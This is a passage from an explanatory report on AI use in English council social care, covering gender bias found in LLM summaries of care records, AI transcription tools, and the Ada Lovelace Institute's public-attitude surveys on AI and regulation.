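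The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, a timeline of the government's plans, includes a campaign from July 2025 to help public bodies complete records. None of the steps it lists up to March 2026 would make these records compulsory for councils. A council could therefore still use a system like OneView without publishing a record.

### AI-written records in social care

Since the fieldwork, many councils have adopted large language models, which can write or summarise case notes. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that more than half of English councils use them to support social workers. The Barking and Dagenham study did not test whether automated summaries describe men and women differently.

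Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with real records from a London council. He used Meta's Llama 3 to make a second version of each record with only the person's gender changed. After checks and exclusions, 617 matched pairs remained. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. The test counts a model as fair if changing only the person's gender leaves the summary otherwise the same.

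Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences. Google's Gemma produced the largest differences. Its summaries focused more on men's physical and mental health and described men's conditions more directly. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in summaries about men. In one example, reported in Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*, a summary described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the summary for a woman with the same notes suggested she was independent.

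This is direct evidence that software can treat otherwise identical records differently because of gender. Carter's earlier work on benefits and family data did not have such evidence. Rickman did not measure whether the wording changed anyone's care, but it could, because councils allocate care according to need. He also left out records that mentioned domestic violence, because swapping the gender might change the situation. The results apply to particular models from 2024, and Google has since released newer versions of Gemma. LSE noted that it was unclear which models councils were using, which a compulsory transparency record could reveal.

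The institute studied social work again in *Scribe and prejudice?*, published in February 2026, after Carter had left. The study covers AI transcription tools, which turn recorded conversations into notes and other documents. Researchers interviewed staff at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that almost all of the 39 social workers interviewed described meaningful benefits. But councils' evaluations focused more on efficiency than on the people receiving care. Barking and Dagenham had similarly set a target for savings but none for residents' outcomes.

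The social workers' enthusiasm complicates the earlier finding about trust, since few users can explain how a language model produces its text. They were probably enthusiastic because a social worker who was present at a conversation can check the notes against her own memory, which she could not do with a OneView alert. Staff may therefore care more about being able to check an output than about understanding the model behind it. Checking can still fail, and CARE (2026), a Christian charity, describes cases in which false warnings of suicidal thoughts reached official records.

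## Surveys of public attitudes at the institute and Carter's link to them

The institute also surveys the public about AI, the kind of work the label "public attitudes researcher" describes. Carter has no documented role in the surveys, but *Critical analytics?* cites one of them and makes recommendations about public participation. Participation goes further than asking people for their opinions, because it gives them a part in decisions about technology that affects them.

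### The two surveys

The Ada Lovelace Institute has run two national surveys with the Alan Turing Institute. The first, *How do people feel about AI?*, came out in 2023 and covered 4,010 adults in Great Britain. The research company Kantar drew the sample from a standing panel of 24,673 adults, whom it had recruited at random. Most answered online, but interviewers telephoned about 250 people who did not use the internet or preferred to talk.

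Earlier surveys had found that few people could explain what AI is, so the researchers asked about 17 specific uses, from unlocking a phone to autonomous weapons. To keep the questionnaire to about 20 minutes, they asked each person about only nine, so roughly 2,000 people answered the questions on most uses.

The second survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, covered 3,513 UK residents in autumn 2024. The National Centre for Social Research invited 5,650 members of its randomly recruited panel, and 62% took part. Everyone answered questions about eight uses of AI. Six came from the first survey, and the two new ones were mental health chatbots and general-purpose large language models such as ChatGPT.

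The first survey included too few people from minority ethnic groups to compare them reliably. The second included extra Black and Asian people, and extra people with low incomes or few digital skills. The researchers wanted at least 380 people in each of the two ethnic groups. They reached 433 Asian respondents but only 198 Black respondents, because the panel had 353 Black members.

| | 2022 survey | 2024 survey |
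|---|---|---|
| Area | Great Britain | United Kingdom |
| Respondents | 4,010 | 3,513 |
| AI uses | 17, nine per person | 8, all put to everyone |
| Had heard of AI for assessing welfare eligibility | 19% | 18% |
| Were concerned about that use | 44% | 59% |
| Said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI | 62% | 72% |

Both surveys used weighting, which counts some people's answers more heavily than others' so that the sample matches the population. In the first survey, the researchers removed the one person who gave their sex as "other", because the only person in that group would have had a very large weight. This reason is statistically sound, and removing one person makes almost no difference to the national percentages. But the removal is also a small example of the problem Carter had described with the census question on sex.

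### The rise from 62% to 72%

The best-known comparison between the surveys is about regulation. In 2022 the researchers asked which measures, if any, "would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used". People could choose as many as they liked, and 62% chose the option of laws and regulations, which the questionnaire described as banning some uses outright and guiding how all AI is used. In 2024, 72% did. The second report paraphrases the question and shortens the option to "laws and regulations". The full wording is in a separate technical report.

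The question was about comfort, not about whether the government should pass a law. Someone who did not choose the option might oppose regulation, doubt it would work, or already feel comfortable. The summary of the first report says that 62% "would like to see" such laws, which is a slightly stronger claim than the question supports.

The change from a British to a UK sample matters little here, because Northern Ireland supplied only 156 of the 3,513 respondents. Even if all 156 had chosen laws and regulations, the unweighted figure for everyone else would still have been about 71%. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. With simple random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference would be about two percentage points, and somewhat more after weighting.

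Other changes are harder to rule out. The second survey used a different panel, asked about fewer uses and gave a definition of AI that mentioned generated text and images. Both surveys offered the same ten concerns about AI in welfare decisions, and the published percentages imply that people chose about 3.5 of them on average in 2022 and 4.2 in 2024. People may have become more worried, or something about the second survey may have led them to tick more boxes.

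A real change in opinion is plausible, since ChatGPT came out two weeks after the first survey began. But the surveys had different respondents, and the Ada Lovelace Institute describes the comparisons as "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence of changes over time".

### Who did the work

Carter's name does not appear in the credits or acknowledgements of either survey. Aidan Peppin, Roshni Modhvadia, Anna Colom, Andrew Strait and Octavia Reeve from the institute co-authored the first report with Helen Margetts, Florence Enock and Miranda Cross from the Turing. Three researchers at the London School of Economics also contributed. Modhvadia and Tvesha Sippy co-authored the second report, with input from Octavia Field Reid and Margetts.

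Between the two surveys, the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed other research on the subject in *What do the public think about AI?* (2023). Colom, Modhvadia and Reeve wrote it and thanked three reviewers. Carter is not named there either.

Carter's absence from the review's credits is the best evidence that public attitudes were not part of her job, because she was probably on the staff when it appeared in October 2023. Her absence from the surveys' credits is weaker evidence, because she may not have joined the institute when the first survey began and had probably left by the end of the second. Credits can leave out people who helped informally, but her Ada Lovelace Institute profile does not mention such work either. Reeve is the only person credited on all three of the first survey, the review and *Critical analytics?*.

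Carter's profile, *Critical analytics?*, the two surveys and the review contain no personal statement by her about AI, including about risks from advanced systems.

### How *Critical analytics?* used the research

The clearest link is the 2022 survey's finding that 19% of people had heard of AI being used in welfare decisions, which the Ada Lovelace Institute cited as evidence of low public awareness. Of the 2,015 people asked, 76% said they had not heard of this use before that day, and the rest were unsure or preferred not to say. It was the least familiar of the 17 uses.

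The figure supports the point about low awareness, but neither survey asked about the uses in the council study, where OneView's alerts concerned children's social care, homelessness and hospital admissions. Awareness of these uses could be even lower, because people at least know that they have applied for a benefit, while a family may never learn that a model has assessed them.

Other results are closer to Carter's subject. In the first survey, 66% were somewhat or very concerned about private companies producing AI to assess welfare eligibility, while 42% were as concerned about universities and academic researchers producing it. In the second, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI. These answers suggest a council buying a system like OneView should expect questions about the supplier as well as the software.

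*Critical analytics?* also cites an earlier review by the institute, *Who cares what the public think?* (2022), to argue that telling people more about how their data is used may not make them trust it. People who know a lot can be as worried as people who know little. The 2022 survey partly supports this. People who had heard of targeted advertising on social media were more likely to think its drawbacks outweighed its benefits, although for several other uses, including cancer detection, people who had heard of the use viewed it more favourably. Transparency records could therefore make residents more suspicious of some council systems. That suspicion may be justified, so it is not a reason to withhold the records.

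### Measuring opinion and sharing decisions

The 2023 review classifies research methods by how much influence they give participants. It classes surveys as consultation because participants answer questions someone else has chosen and have no say in what happens next. Interviews and focus groups allow fuller answers but usually count as consultation too. Citizens' juries, in which a varied group of people hears evidence and agrees recommendations, can give participants real influence, but only if decision-makers act on the results.

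Suppose a council is considering a system that sends alerts about children at risk. It could survey 1,000 residents, find that 60% are worried, and buy the system anyway. Or, before signing a contract, it could bring together parents, social workers and other residents and agree with them what the system must achieve and how many false alarms would justify stopping its use. The survey would give a better estimate of opinion across the borough, but members of the much smaller group could question the supplier, change their minds and set conditions that the council had agreed to follow.

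*Critical analytics?* recommends something close to the second approach, asking councils to set success criteria with the people a system will affect most. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that without such criteria, residents and frontline workers risk becoming experimental subjects "without their knowledge or consent". It matters who sets the criteria because groups in the case study had different priorities. Procurement documents at Barking and Dagenham emphasised savings, the team introducing OneView looked for accuracy and alerts staff could act on, and frontline workers wanted relevant and useful information. The researchers found no evidence that residents or frontline staff had helped develop the criteria.

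This is a good argument, because the choice of measure determines whose interests count. But the recommendation would be hard to carry out in child protection, where the parents most affected may be in dispute with the council and afraid to speak openly. A panel of volunteers could easily leave them out.

Councils might also consult residents only after making the real decision. In its review, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned against using participation as a "tick-box exercise" and noted that it can fail when governments do not carry out the recommendations. In the 2024 survey, 50% of people said their views and values were not represented in current decisions about AI, while 27% said they were. These figures suggest dissatisfaction with how the decisions are made, but they do not show how many people would spend a weekend taking part in one.

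### What residents themselves might say

The surveys cannot show what it is like to be the subject of a system such as OneView. Based on population alone, a UK sample of 3,513 would include about 11 people from Barking and Dagenham, and perhaps none whom the software had flagged. Anyone who had been flagged might not know it. In the 2022 survey, 11% reported some or a lot of personal experience of AI being used to assess welfare eligibility, but most of them probably could not have been sure. The second survey dropped the question about personal experience for uses of this kind because people would probably find it difficult to answer.

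Council staff told the researchers that residents were often frustrated at having to explain their situation repeatedly, and the head of one service described residents dealing with up to five services that failed to connect with each other. These interviews are useful evidence of a problem that shared records might solve, but they do not show whether those residents would accept a social worker seeing their debts if it meant telling their story only once.

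Staff also could not say what happened to people after an alert. One interviewee said the council could not count how many people had come to its housing and debt advice service because of OneView and left with a good result: "We know it's working but we don't know how."

Interviews with families the system had flagged could show whether they knew about it, whether the information was correct, and whether the contact helped. A council would also need to compare them with similar families it had not flagged, since some flagged families would have found help anyway. Neither Carter's thesis nor *Critical analytics?* includes such interviews.
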